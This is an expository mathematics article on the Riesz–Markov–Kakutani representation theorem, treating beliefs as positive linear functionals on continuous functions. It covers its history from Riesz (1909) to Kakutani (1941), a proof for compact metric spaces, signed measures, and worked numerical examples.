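# Weak-* convergence of measures and Riesz–Markov duality: beliefs as functionals on continuous functions

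## Measures, expectations and continuous functions

Probability theory can represent beliefs about an uncertain outcome as a probability measure, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each event, or as a rule that assigns an expected value to each quantity that depends on the outcome, such as the payout of a bet. The probabilities determine the expected values. The Riesz–Markov theorem gives a converse. On a compact space, every consistent assignment of expected values to the continuous functions comes from exactly one probability measure. Frigyes Riesz proved the theorem for intervals in 1909, and others later generalised it.

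One can therefore treat a belief as a function whose inputs are functions. The weak-* topology then defines when two beliefs are close. Treating beliefs this way is also the starting point of infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for agents whose uncertainty does not reduce to a single probability measure. One difficulty is that most events do not correspond to continuous functions.

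### Compact spaces

A metric space is a set with a distance d. Distances are never negative, d(x, y) is 0 exactly when x = y, d(x, y) = d(y, x), and d satisfies the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The real line with d(x, y) = |x − y| is the standard example. A set is open if it contains a small ball around each of its points, and closed if its complement is open.

A metric space X is compact if every sequence in X has a subsequence that converges to a point of X. The interval [0,1] is compact, but (0,1) is not, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … converges to 0, which lies outside the interval. The real line is not compact either, because 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence.

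Many textbooks instead call X compact if every family of open sets that covers X contains finitely many sets that also cover it. The two definitions agree for metric spaces. Pain proves in *Convergence of probability measures and limit theorems* that a metric space X is compact exactly when it is complete (a sequence whose terms bunch together has a limit in X) and, for every ε > 0, finitely many balls of radius ε cover it. This characterization is probably the best guide to intuition, because a compact space then behaves like a finite one up to any fixed error.

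Most of the examples will use one of two compact spaces, the interval [0,1] or a space of histories. In the theory of agents, a history is an infinite sequence of actions and observations; in the simplest version, it has a single symbol, 0 or 1, at each of the times 1, 2, 3, and so on. The distance between two different histories is (1/2)^t, where t is the time at which they first differ. The histories 0000… and 0001000… first differ at time 4, so their distance is 1/16. Two histories with different first symbols are 1/2 apart, which is the maximum distance.

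This space is compact, and the proof is short. Take any sequence of histories. Infinitely many of them share a first symbol; keep those and discard the rest. Infinitely many of the survivors share a second symbol; keep those, and continue. The shared symbols spell out a history h. Now pick one history from the first list of survivors, a later one from the second list, a later one still from the third. The k-th pick agrees with h on the first k symbols, so its distance from h is at most (1/2)^(k+1), and the picks converge to h. (Replace "share a symbol" by "lie in the same half of the interval" and the same argument works for [0,1].)

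### Continuous functions and indicator functions

A real-valued function f on X is continuous if f(x_n) converges to f(x) whenever x_n converges to x. For example, f(x) = x² is continuous on [0,1]. C(X) is the set of all continuous real-valued functions on X. The sup norm ‖f‖ is the largest value of |f(x)|, which always exists when X is compact. The distance between two functions is the norm of their difference. For f(x) = x and g(x) = x² on [0,1], ‖f − g‖ = 1/4, because x − x² is largest at x = 1/2.

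A function f on the history space is continuous exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a time T such that any two histories that agree up to time T have values of f within ε of each other. In other words, an observer who waits long enough can estimate f to any desired accuracy, and the waiting time for a given accuracy is the same for all histories.

A single T suffices because the space of histories is compact. Suppose that for some ε no T works. Then for each T, some two histories g_T and h_T agree up to time T, but f(g_T) and f(h_T) differ by more than ε. By compactness, some subsequence of the g_T converges to a history h, and the matching h_T converge to the same h. Since f is continuous, f(g_T) and f(h_T) both converge to f(h) along this subsequence, which contradicts their differing by more than ε.

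A typical continuous function on histories is the discounted sum

f(h) = h_1/2 + h_2/4 + h_3/8 + …,

where h_t is the symbol at time t. Histories that agree up to time T have sums within (1/2)^T of each other. If a 1 stands for a reward, this is a total reward in which later rewards count for less.

An event is a set A of outcomes, and its indicator function 1_A is 1 on A and 0 off it. On the history space, 1_A is continuous for some events and discontinuous for others.

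The indicator of the event "the first symbol is 1" is continuous. If histories h_n converge to h, their distance from h is eventually below 1/2, so they have the same first symbol as h and the indicator takes the same value on them as on h. The same argument applies to any event determined by the first T symbols, such as "at least three of the first ten symbols are 1".

Let B be the event that a 1 occurs at some time, and let h_n be the history with a single 1, at time n. The distance between h_n and the all-zero history is (1/2)^n, so the h_n converge to the all-zero history. But the indicator of B is 1 at every h_n and 0 at the all-zero history, so it is not continuous. No finite stretch of zeros rules out a later 1, so no fixed waiting time is always long enough to settle whether B occurs.

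Events of the first kind are the only ones with continuous indicators. This follows from the criterion above with ε = 1/2, since two indicator values within 1/2 of each other must be equal, and so some finite T settles the event.

On the interval [0,1], the only continuous indicators are the constants 0 and 1, because a continuous function on an interval cannot pass from 0 to 1 without taking the values in between. These constants are the indicators of the impossible event and the certain event. Even an event as simple as "x is below 1/2" has a discontinuous indicator.

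### Measures and their expectations

A probability measure on X assigns a probability to each Borel set. The Borel sets are the smallest family of subsets of X that contains the open sets and is closed under complements and countable unions. In [0,1], the single point {1/2} is a Borel set because its complement is open. The set of rational numbers in [0,1] is also Borel because it is a countable union of single points. On the history space, B is open and therefore Borel.

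A probability measure μ assigns a number μ(A) ≥ 0 to each Borel set A, with μ(X) = 1, and the probability of a countable union of disjoint sets is the sum of their probabilities. The uniform measure on [0,1] assigns each interval its length. The point mass δ_x puts all its probability on the point x. The fair-coin measure on histories gives probability (1/2)^T to the set of histories that begin with a given string of T symbols.

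The expectation of f under μ, written μ(f), is the integral of f. If f takes finitely many values, μ(f) is the sum of each value times its probability. If f is continuous, we can approximate μ(f) by rounding the values of f to a grid, then refine the grid. For example, if f(x) = x and μ is the uniform measure on [0, 1], rounding down to tenths gives the values 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 with probability 1/10 each, and the sum is 0.45. Rounding down to hundredths gives 0.495. Rounding down in steps of 1/n changes the result by at most 1/n, so the sums converge to μ(f) = 1/2 as n grows. For the point mass δ_x at x, δ_x(f) = f(x).

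Probabilities are a special case of expectations, since μ(A) = μ(1_A). In *Basic structure and methods of proof for random probability measures*, Koskinen (2022) uses this identity to recover the measure of a set from the integral, then makes a less obvious move from the probabilities of events to the expectations of continuous functions. The event B, that a 1 eventually occurs, illustrates why this could work. Let B_T be the event that a 1 occurs by time T. Its indicator is continuous and has fair-coin expectation 1 − (1/2)^T, which is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for T = 1, 2 and 3. As T grows, these indicators approach 1_B from below and their expectations rise to 1, the probability of B, even though 1_B itself is not continuous.

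### Functionals

A functional is a rule L that assigns a real number L(f) to each f in C(X). For example, "evaluate f at 1/2" is a functional on C([0,1]). A functional L is linear if L(af + bg) = aL(f) + bL(g) for all numbers a and b, positive if L(f) ≥ 0 whenever f ≥ 0 everywhere, and normalised if L(1) = 1, where the 1 in L(1) is the constant function. Every probability measure μ gives a functional f ↦ μ(f) with all three properties.

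The conditions are independent, and small examples on [0,1] show what each of them excludes:

- L(f) = the maximum of f is positive and normalised but not linear. The functions x and 1 − x each have maximum 1, and so does their sum.
- L(f) = 2f(0) − f(1) is linear and normalised but not positive. It assigns −1 to the function x, which is never negative.
- L(f) = f(0) + f(1) is linear and positive but assigns 2 to the constant 1.

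Because L is linear and positive, if f ≥ g everywhere, then L(f) − L(g) = L(f − g) ≥ 0, so L(f) ≥ L(g). Every f lies between the constants −‖f‖ and ‖f‖, so |L(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ when L is normalised. (*Another Riesz Representation Theorem* (2018) gives the bound |L(f)| ≤ L(1)‖f‖ for functionals that need not be normalised.) Applying the bound for normalised L to f − g gives |L(f) − L(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖. L therefore takes close values on functions that are uniformly close, without a separate assumption that L is continuous.

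### The finite case

Suppose X has n points, any two of them at distance 1. A convergent sequence in X is eventually constant, so every function on X is continuous, indicators included. Let e_i be the function that is 1 at point i and 0 elsewhere. Any function f is then a sum

f = f(1)e_1 + f(2)e_2 + … + f(n)e_n.

Let L be a positive, normalised linear functional, and set p_i = L(e_i). By linearity,

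L(f) = f(1)p_1 + f(2)p_2 + … + f(n)p_n.

Positivity gives p_i ≥ 0, because e_i ≥ 0. The e_i add up to the constant function 1, so normalisation gives p_1 + … + p_n = L(1) = 1. The numbers p_i therefore form a probability vector, and L(f) is the expectation of f under it. This vector is unique, since the expectation of e_i under any vector is its i-th entry. Conversely, every probability vector defines a positive, normalised linear functional by the same formula. So on a finite set, probability vectors and positive, normalised linear functionals correspond one to one, and Wang remarks that the proof uses only elementary linear algebra.

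Suppose the points are rain, cloud and sun, and let e_1, e_2 and e_3 be the bets that pay 1 in rain, cloud and sun respectively, and 0 otherwise. If someone's expected values L(e_1), L(e_2) and L(e_3) are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then a bet that pays 10 in rain, 4 under cloud and −2 in sun must have expected value 2 + 1.2 − 1 = 2.2. The probability of "no sun" is L(e_1 + e_2) = 0.5. The values of L on these three indicator functions determine the whole belief.

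### What goes wrong on [0,1]

Part of this recipe still works on the history space. For each finite string, the set of histories that begin with it has a continuous indicator, so L assigns that set a number. The four strings of length 2 get non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the numbers for 00 and 01 add up to the number for 0. At each time T, L therefore gives a probability vector with 2^T entries. L does not directly give a probability for B or for any single infinite history.

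On [0,1] the recipe fails at the first step. The analogue of e_i would be the indicator of a single point, say a = 1/2. This function is not continuous, because it is 1 at a and 0 at a + 1/n for every n ≥ 2, although a + 1/n converges to a. L is defined only on continuous functions, so it cannot be applied to this indicator. *The Riesz-Markov-Kakutani theorem*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes the obstacle for Borel sets E in general: one would like to define μ(E) as the value of the functional at 1_E, but 1_E is usually not continuous.

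Continuous functions cannot uniformly approximate the indicator of a non-isolated point a. Suppose a continuous g stays within c of the indicator. Then g(a) is within c of 1. By continuity, g(a) is also within c of 0, because g is within c of 0 at every other point near a. Both can hold only if c ≥ 1/2.

A weaker kind of approximation is still possible. Let f_n(x) = max(1 − n|x − a|, 0) be the tent function that equals 1 at a and falls linearly to 0 at distance 1/n on either side. Pain uses functions of this form to approximate the indicator of any closed set from above. As n grows, the tents shrink and the numbers L(f_n) decrease but stay nonnegative, so they have a limit. That limit is a natural candidate for the probability of a.

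For the functional L(f) = ½f(0) + ½∫f(x)dx, with the integral taken over [0,1], only half of a tent at 0 fits in the interval. Its area is 1/(2n), so L(f_n) = 1/2 + 1/(4n), which is 0.525 for n = 10 and tends to 1/2, the correct probability of that point. For the plain integral L(f) = ∫f(x)dx, a tent at 1/2 has area 1/n, so the limit is 0, as it is at every other point. Every point then has probability 0, yet L(1) = 1. The probabilities of single points are therefore not enough to rebuild L, even when we compute them as limits, and any replacement for the finite recipe has to deal with larger sets.

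At most one measure can correspond to L. Pain proves that two probability measures on a metric space are equal if they give every bounded continuous function the same expectation, and Koskinen points out that on [0,1] the functions 1, x, x², x³, … already suffice. It is less clear whether every L has a corresponding measure, because a measure must add up correctly over countable families of disjoint sets, while linearity covers only finite sums.

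The other difficulty is to say what it means for two beliefs to be close, because the answer can depend on whether we compare probabilities of events or expectations of continuous functions. Suppose one person is certain that the history will be all zeros, and another is certain that it will contain a single 1, at time 20. The first gives the event "a 1 occurs at some time" probability 0, and the second gives it probability 1. Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event, is therefore 1, the maximum. But their expectations of the discounted sum differ by only (1/2)^20, which is less than one in a million. As the time of the 1 increases, the difference between their expectations of any given continuous function tends to 0.

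## 1909 to 1941: from linear functionals to measures

Riesz showed in 1909 that when X is an interval, every positive linear functional on C(X) comes from a measure. By 1941 other mathematicians had extended the theorem to all compact metric spaces and to compact spaces whose topology does not come from a distance.

### Riesz's theorem on an interval

Jacques Hadamard had already published a formula for the continuous linear functionals on C([a,b]) in 1903. Willem (2013), in *Epilogue*, quotes it in translation. Hadamard applied the functional U to a narrow bump centred at x and wrote Φ(x, m) for the result, where a larger m means a narrower bump. He then showed that

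U(f) = the limit of ∫f(x)Φ(x, m)dx as m → ∞.

This describes U by an infinite family of functions, and a different choice of bump gives a different family. Riesz wanted a single function. He had proved in 1907 that every continuous linear functional on the square-integrable functions has the form f ↦ ∫f(x)a(x)dx for some fixed function a. In *L'évolution de la notion d'intégrale depuis Lebesgue*, a lecture given forty years later, Riesz (1949) recalled asking whether the same formula works for continuous functions.

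Evaluation at 1/2 is a linear functional on the continuous functions on [0,1] that cannot be written as integration against a density. Suppose there were an integrable function a with f(1/2) = ∫f(x)a(x)dx for every continuous f on [0,1]. Let f_n be the tent function that equals 1 at 1/2 and falls to 0 at distance 1/n. The left side is then 1 for every n, but the right side tends to 0 because f_n never exceeds 1 and is 0 outside an interval of length 2/n.

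Riesz's solution was to use an integral that Thomas Stieltjes had introduced in 1894. An ordinary integral is a limit of sums of terms f(x_k)(x_k − x_{k−1}), where the points x_k cut the interval into short pieces. Stieltjes replaced the length x_k − x_{k−1} by the increment α(x_k) − α(x_{k−1}) of a function α. By Riesz's theorem, if A is linear on C([0,1]) and |A(f)| ≤ M‖f‖ for some constant M, then

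A(f) = ∫f(x)dα(x)

for some function α of bounded variation. Bounded variation means that the sums of |α(x_k) − α(x_{k−1})| stay below a fixed bound however finely one cuts the interval, and the least such bound is the total variation of α. For evaluation at 1/2, α is 0 to the left of 1/2 and 1 to the right. Its value at 1/2 itself makes no difference. In general, A determines α up to an added constant at every point where α is continuous.

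Cedeño-Pérez, Reyna-Castañeda and Sandoval-Romero (2026) note in *From Riesz to Kakutani* that if A is positive, α can be chosen to be non-decreasing. If A is also normalised and α(0) = 0, then α rises from 0 to 1. At each interior point x where α is continuous, α(x) is the probability of an outcome of at most x, which is the value of the cumulative distribution function at x.

Consider again the functional L(f) = ½f(0) + ½∫f(x)dx, for which α(0) = 0 and α(x) = ½ + x/2 for x > 0. If we divide [0,1] into tenths, the first piece has increment 0.55, because it includes the jump at 0, and each of the other nine has increment 0.05. For f(x) = x, evaluated at the left end of each piece, the Stieltjes sum is 0 × 0.55 + 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.9) = 0.225. Dividing into hundredths gives 0.2475, and the exact value is L(f) = 0.25.

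Grattan-Guinness (2008), in *Riesz, Frigyes*, calls the theorem a landmark in functional analysis. Riesz thought its most interesting consequence was that Henri Lebesgue soon absorbed the Stieltjes integral into his own theory of integration, by a change of variable. The new variable is the height s = α(x), and x(s) is the point at which α reaches height s. In the example, x(s) = 0 for s up to 1/2, because α jumps over those heights at 0, and x(s) = 2s − 1 afterwards. Then L(f) is the ordinary integral of f(x(s)) over s from 0 to 1. Programmers simulate a distribution in the same way, by drawing s uniformly from [0,1] and outputting x(s).

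### Daniell's integral

The Stieltjes integral depends on the order of the points on a line, and a general compact space has no such order. In 1913 Johann Radon replaced the function α with a function of sets, which let him treat compact subsets of n-dimensional space. In 1915 Maurice Fréchet started from a measure and defined integrals on abstract sets, which need no geometric structure. Percy Daniell did the reverse in 1918, taking the integral as given and constructing the measure from it.

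In Riesz's presentation of Daniell's method, one begins with any set and a class of elementary functions on it. The class contains the constant 1, and with any functions it also contains their linear combinations and absolute values. On this class there is a functional A that is linear and positive and satisfies one more condition:

if elementary functions φ_n decrease to 0 at every point, then A(φ_n) → 0.

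Suppose that elementary functions φ_n increase to a function f, which need not be elementary, and that the numbers A(φ_n) stay bounded. Daniell defines A(f) as their limit. This limit does not depend on the choice of sequence. To prove this, let ψ be any elementary function with ψ ≤ f. The functions max(ψ − φ_n, 0) decrease to 0 everywhere, so their values under A tend to 0. Since ψ ≤ φ_n + max(ψ − φ_n, 0), A(ψ) is at most the limit of the A(φ_n). If a second sequence also increases to f, each of its members is such a ψ, so the limit of its values under A is at most that of the first sequence. By symmetry, the two limits are equal.

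Taking differences of such functions f enlarges the class again. If the indicator of a set belongs to this larger class (after an adjustment for sets of measure zero), the measure of the set is the value of A at that indicator. For example, the event B on the space of histories, that a 1 eventually occurs, gets its fair-coin probability from the continuous indicators of "a 1 occurs by time T".

Marshall Stone's axiom of 1948 covers the case where the elementary functions do not include the constant 1. It requires min(u, 1) to be elementary whenever u is. Willem explains that, under this axiom, starting from Daniell's integral is equivalent to starting from Fréchet's measure.

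Daniell's condition on decreasing sequences gives countable additivity. If E is the union of disjoint sets E_1, E_2, …, then the indicators of the part of E outside E_1, …, E_n decrease to 0 as n grows. When A comes from a measure, countable additivity amounts to the measures of these remaining parts tending to 0. On an abstract set, Daniell has to assume the condition because some positive linear functionals violate it, such as the one that assigns each convergent sequence its limit. On a compact space, with the continuous functions as the elementary ones, the condition follows from positivity.

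### Dini's theorem

By a theorem of Ulisse Dini, if continuous functions f_n on a compact space decrease to 0 at every point, then they converge to 0 uniformly, meaning ‖f_n‖ → 0.

The proof is short for a compact metric space. The norms ‖f_n‖ decrease, so if they do not tend to 0, they all stay above some ε > 0. Each f_n attains its maximum at some point x_n, so f_n(x_n) ≥ ε. By compactness, a subsequence of the x_n converges to a point x. For any fixed m and every n ≥ m in the subsequence, f_m(x_n) ≥ f_n(x_n) ≥ ε, because the functions decrease. As n grows, continuity of f_m gives f_m(x) ≥ ε. This holds for every m, which contradicts f_m(x) → 0.

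For example, the functions x^n(1 − x) on [0,1] decrease to 0 at every point. Their maximum, at x = n/(n + 1), is 0.25 for n = 1, about 0.039 for n = 9 and about 0.0037 for n = 99. The functions x^n also decrease at every point, but their limit is discontinuous, equal to 1 at x = 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the supremum of the distance between x^n and this limit does not shrink. Dini's theorem therefore covers a decreasing sequence f_n with limit f only when f is continuous, in which case it applies to f_n − f.

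If continuous functions f_n decrease pointwise to 0 on a compact space X, then ‖f_n‖ → 0 by Dini's theorem. Every positive linear functional L on C(X) satisfies |L(f)| ≤ L(1)‖f‖, so L(f_n) → 0 and L satisfies Daniell's condition.

### The theorem on compact spaces

Majer and Mantegazza (2025) write in *A Quick Proof of the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani Representation Theorem* that Stefan Banach proved the theorem for compact metric spaces in 1937. Banach's proof is in a note he contributed to Stanisław Saks's textbook *Theory of the Integral*. Cedeño-Pérez and colleagues instead credit this step to a paper Riesz published in the same year. Majer and Mantegazza add that extending the theorem from an interval to a compact metric space needs no substantially new idea.

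Andrey Markov Jr., the son of the Markov of Markov chains, then extended the result to some non-compact spaces. Majer and Mantegazza date his work to 1939, but the journal's archive has the paper, Markoff (1938), *On mean values and exterior densities*, as received on 23 March 1938 and published in that year's volume. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani proved the theorem for every compact Hausdorff space. A space is Hausdorff if any two different points have disjoint open sets around them, which holds in every metric space. "Compact" here has its open-cover meaning. The full statement is:

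> Let X be a compact Hausdorff space and L a positive linear functional on C(X). Then there is exactly one regular Borel measure μ on X such that L(f) = μ(f) for every f in C(X).

A measure μ is regular if, for every Borel set E, μ(E) is the infimum of μ(U) over open sets U that contain E and the supremum of μ(K) over compact sets K inside E. Taking f = 1 gives μ(X) = L(1), so μ is a probability measure exactly when L is normalised.

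Every finite Borel measure on a compact metric space is regular, so the theorem need not mention regularity there. For compact Hausdorff spaces in general, uniqueness requires it. The usual counterexample is the space of ordinals (the continuation of 0, 1, 2, … past infinity) up to and including the first uncountable one, Ω. Evaluation at Ω is integration against the point mass at Ω, but it is also integration against a non-regular measure that gives the single point Ω measure 0.

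Spaces like this one make Kakutani's theorem harder than Banach's. The continuous functions directly determine the measure only on the Baire sets, the smallest σ-algebra that makes every continuous function measurable. In a metric space these are all the Borel sets, because a closed set F is where the continuous function "distance from x to F" equals 0. In a general compact Hausdorff space, some Borel sets may not be Baire sets, and extending the measure to them requires a separate topological argument.

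### Proof for a compact metric space

Let X be a compact metric space and L a positive linear functional on C(X). We can assume that L is normalised, meaning L(1) = 1, without losing generality. If L(1) = c > 0, then L/c is normalised, and multiplying its representing measure by c gives the measure for L. If L(1) = 0, then the bound |L(f)| ≤ L(1)‖f‖∞ gives L(f) = 0 for every f, so μ = 0 represents L.

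The proof begins with open sets. For an open set U, call a continuous function g a candidate for U if 0 ≤ g ≤ 1 everywhere and g = 0 outside U. Define

μ(U) = the supremum of L(g) over all candidates g for U.

Candidates lie below the indicator 1_U, so the supremum approximates from below the value L would give 1_U if 1_U were continuous. Since the constant 1 is a candidate for X, μ(X) = L(1) = 1. Many textbooks also require the support of g, the closure of the set where g is not 0, to lie inside U. NTNU leaves as homework the proof that this does not change the supremum. For the proof, we can replace g with max(g − ε, 0), whose support lies in the closed set where g ≥ ε, inside U, and whose value under L is at most ε smaller than L(g).

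In a metric space, a single sequence of candidates is enough to determine μ(U). Let u_n(x) = min(1, n·d(x, X∖U)), where d(x, X∖U) is the distance from x to the complement of U. (If U = X, let u_n = 1.) These functions are continuous and increase to 1_U. For any candidate g, the functions max(g − u_n, 0) decrease to 0 everywhere. By Dini's theorem, their values under L tend to 0, so L(g) is at most the limit of L(u_n), and hence L(u_n) → μ(U).

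The same argument works for countable unions. Let U be the union of open sets U_1, U_2, …, and let u_{k,n} be the functions just defined, for the set U_k. Put s_n = u_{1,n} + u_{2,n} + … + u_{n,n}. The s_n increase, and at every point of U their limit is at least 1. So for any candidate g for U, max(g − s_n, 0) decreases to 0 everywhere, and by Dini's theorem L(g) is at most the limit of L(s_n). By linearity L(s_n) is at most μ(U_1) + … + μ(U_n). Therefore

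μ(U) ≤ μ(U_1) + μ(U_2) + …

We extend μ to every subset E of X by setting μ*(E) equal to the infimum of μ(U) over open sets U that contain E. μ* agrees with μ on open sets because μ(U) can only grow as U grows. The inequality for countable unions also holds for μ*. Given sets E_k and ε > 0, we choose open sets U_k containing E_k with μ(U_k) ≤ μ*(E_k) + ε/2^k, apply the inequality for μ to the sets U_k, and let ε tend to 0.

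In general μ* does not add up over all disjoint sets. Constantin Carathéodory's solution was to keep only the sets A that split every other set cleanly, in the sense that

μ*(E) = μ*(E∩A) + μ*(E∖A) for every subset E of X.

By Carathéodory's theorem, complements and countable unions of such sets are also such sets. μ* is countably additive on them. If A_1 and A_2 are disjoint, splitting A_1∪A_2 by A_1 gives μ*(A_1∪A_2) = μ*(A_1) + μ*(A_2), and likewise for any finite number of sets. The measure of a countable disjoint union is therefore at least every finite sum, hence at least the infinite sum, and countable subadditivity gives the reverse inequality.

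It remains to show that open sets U split every set cleanly. The inequality for unions already gives μ*(E) ≤ μ*(E∩U) + μ*(E∖U), so only the reverse is needed. It suffices to prove it when E is an open set V, because every E lies in open sets whose measure is as close to μ*(E) as one likes. Choose a candidate g for V∩U with L(g) ≥ μ(V∩U) − ε and with its support K inside V∩U. The set V∖K is open and contains V∖U. Choose a candidate h for V∖K with L(h) ≥ μ(V∖K) − ε. Since g is 0 outside K and h is 0 on K, their sum never exceeds 1, so g + h is a candidate for V. Linearity then gives

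μ(V) ≥ L(g + h) = L(g) + L(h) ≥ μ(V∩U) + μ*(V∖U) − 2ε.

Letting ε tend to 0 shows that all open sets pass the test. All Borel sets therefore pass it too, and μ* restricted to the Borel sets is a probability measure μ.

To check that L(f) = μ(f), it is enough to consider f with values between 0 and 1, since one can shift and rescale any other continuous function into this range. Cut the range of f into N layers of height 1/N. For k = 1, …, N let

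f_k = min(max(f − (k − 1)/N, 0), 1/N),

the part of f between the heights (k − 1)/N and k/N. These parts add up to f. Let U_k be the open set where f > k/N. The function N·f_k is a candidate for U_{k−1}, so L(N·f_k) ≤ μ(U_{k−1}). It equals 1 on U_k, so every candidate for U_k lies below it, and μ(U_k) ≤ L(N·f_k). The expectation μ(N·f_k) lies between the same two numbers, because N·f_k lies between the indicators of U_k and U_{k−1}. Add up the layers and divide by N. Both L(f) and μ(f) then lie between

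(μ(U_1) + … + μ(U_N))/N and (μ(U_0) + … + μ(U_{N−1}))/N.

These bounds differ by at most 1/N. Since N is arbitrary, L(f) = μ(f).

For uniqueness, let ν be another Borel measure with ν(f) = L(f) for every continuous f. For an open set U, the functions u_n increase to 1_U, so ν(U) = lim ν(u_n) = lim L(u_n) = μ(U). For a Borel set E, every open U containing E satisfies ν(E) ≤ ν(U) = μ(U), and taking the infimum over U gives ν(E) ≤ μ(E). The same holds for the complement of E. Under both measures, E and its complement have total measure 1, so neither inequality can be strict, and ν(E) = μ(E).

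Majer and Mantegazza use Dini's theorem only once, by working one dimension higher. For continuous u ≤ v, they assign the size L(v − u) to the region of pairs (x, t) with u(x) ≤ t < v(x). If such a region is a disjoint union of countably many others, given by u_n and v_n, then at each x the lengths v_n(x) − u_n(x) add up to v(x) − u(x). The partial sums are continuous and increase to a continuous limit, so they converge uniformly by Dini's theorem, and the sizes therefore add up too. Carathéodory's theorem extends the size to a measure on a larger family of subsets of X × ℝ, and the measure of a set E in X is the extended size of E × [0,1). If Daniell's condition replaces Dini's theorem, the same steps prove the existence of a measure for Daniell's integral, with no topology on X.

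### An example in numbers

Apply the construction to L(f) = ½f(0) + ½∫f(x)dx on [0,1], starting with the open set U = (0,1]. (It is open as a subset of [0,1], since its complement there is the single point 0.) The distance from x to the complement is x, so u_n(x) = min(1, nx). This function is 0 at 0 and its integral is 1 − 1/(2n), so

L(u_n) = ½ − 1/(4n),

which is 0.25, 0.475 and 0.4975 for n = 1, 10 and 100. The limit is μ((0,1]) = ½, which leaves μ({0}) = ½. The functions 1 − u_n = max(0, 1 − nx) are the half-tents at 0 from before, whose values ½ + 1/(4n) decrease to the same number.

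The construction also applies to sets that are far from open, such as the set Q of rational numbers in [0,1], whose indicator is discontinuous at every point. List the rationals other than 0 as q_1, q_2, …, and cover each q_k by an open interval of length at most ε/2^k that does not contain 0. Cover 0 by [0, ε). The interval around q_k has measure at most ε/2^(k+1), and [0, ε) has measure ½ + ε/2, so the union of the cover has measure at most ½ + ε. Since Q contains 0, its measure is at least ½. Because ε is arbitrary, μ(Q) = ½. The belief therefore assigns probability ½ to a rational outcome, all of it at 0.

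For f(x) = x with N = 10 layers, U_k is the set where x > k/10, and μ(U_k) = ½(1 − k/10). The lower and upper bounds in the proof are 0.225 and 0.275, and L(f) = 0.25 lies between them.

### Signed measures and the dual of C(X)

Riesz's theorem of 1909 also covered linear functionals that are not positive, provided that |L(f)| ≤ M‖f‖ for some M. The smallest such M is the norm of L, written ‖L‖, and the set of all such functionals is the dual of C(X). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Riesz representation theorem* gives the general version for compact Hausdorff spaces, which identifies this dual with M(X), the finite signed measures on X (only the regular ones if X is not metrizable). A finite signed measure is the difference of two non-negative finite measures. The smallest possible combined mass of such a pair is the signed measure's total variation, which equals the norm of the functional.

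The positive case implies this one. Given L in the dual, define for f ≥ 0

L⁺(f) = the supremum of L(g) over continuous g with 0 ≤ g ≤ f.

L⁺ is additive. If 0 ≤ g ≤ f_1 + f_2, then g_1 = min(g, f_1) lies between 0 and f_1, and g_2 = g − g_1 lies between 0 and f_2. So L(g) = L(g_1) + L(g_2) ≤ L⁺(f_1) + L⁺(f_2). The opposite inequality holds because any g_1 and g_2 within these bounds add up to a function between 0 and f_1 + f_2. L⁺ therefore extends to a positive linear functional on C(X), since each function in C(X) is a difference of two non-negative ones. Taking g = f gives L⁺(f) ≥ L(f), so L⁻ = L⁺ − L is positive too. L⁺ and L⁻ each come from a measure, and L comes from the difference of these measures. L⁺ is the smallest linear functional that is at least L and at least 0 on non-negative functions. Riesz mentions in his lecture that he introduced such smallest upper bounds at the Bologna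 congress of 1928. With them he could decompose functionals without writing them as Stieltjes integrals.

The norm of L equals the total variation of μ. If g is continuous and 0 ≤ g ≤ 1, then 2g − 1 has values between −1 and 1, so ‖L‖ ≥ L(2g − 1) = 2L(g) − L(1). The supremum of the right side over all such g is 2L⁺(1) − L(1) = L⁺(1) + L⁻(1). This is the total mass of the two measures, so ‖L‖ is at least the total variation. It cannot be larger, because |μ(f)| is at most ‖f‖ times the total variation of μ.

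For example, the functional L(f) = 2f(0) − f(1) on [0,1] corresponds to the signed measure 2δ_0 − δ_1, which has total variation 3. The function 1 − 2x has norm 1 and L(1 − 2x) = 2 + 1 = 3, so the norm of L is also 3.

Riesz had an early form of this equality within months. In a note of 14 March 1910, Riesz, in *Sur certains systèmes d'équations fonctionnelles et l'approximation des fonctions continues*, took continuous functions f_1, f_2, … with prescribed values c_1, c_2, … and asked when some α of total variation at most M satisfies ∫f_k dα = c_k for every k. The answer is that it exists exactly when

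|a_1c_1 + … + a_nc_n| ≤ M·‖a_1f_1 + … + a_nf_n‖

for every n and all numbers a_1, …, a_n. If one of the functions is the constant 1 with prescribed value 1, and M = 1, then the solution is a probability measure: its positive and negative parts have masses that differ by 1 and add up to at most 1, so the negative part is 0.

This gives a test for a partial list of expected values. Suppose someone assigns expected value 1 to the constant 1, 0.3 to x and 0.05 to x² on [0,1]. They must then assign 0.05 − 0.18 + 0.09 = −0.04 to (x − 0.3)² = x² − 0.6x + 0.09. This function is never negative, so no probability measure has these expectations. Riesz's inequality also fails for 0.245 − (x − 0.3)², which lies between −0.245 and 0.245 but is assigned 0.285. If the expected value of x² is 0.09 instead, the point mass at 0.3 has all three expectations.

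The total variation distance between two probability measures μ and ν is half the total variation of μ − ν. Because μ and ν both have total mass 1, the positive and negative parts of μ − ν have equal mass, and this mass is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν assign to the same event. For example, δ_0 − δ_1 has total variation 2, so δ_0 and δ_1 are at distance 1. Twice the distance is also the supremum of μ(f) − ν(f) over all continuous f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1. The beliefs "all zeros" and "a single 1, at time n" stay at distance 1 for every n because the function that best separates them changes with n.

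### Machine-checked proofs

The positive version of the theorem has two formal proofs in which a computer has checked every inference. Hirata (2024), in *The Riesz Representation Theorem*, wrote one for the proof assistant Isabelle, following about ten pages of Walter Rudin's textbook *Real and Complex Analysis*. It covers positive linear functionals on the continuous functions with compact support, both real-valued and complex-valued, on a locally compact Hausdorff space. In such a space, every point lies in an open set that is contained in a compact set. On a compact space every continuous function has compact support, so the theorem of 1941 is a special case. The accompanying document, Hirata (2025), *Riesz Representation Theorem*, has separate statements for compact Hausdorff spaces and for compact spaces whose topology comes from a distance, which is the case proved above.

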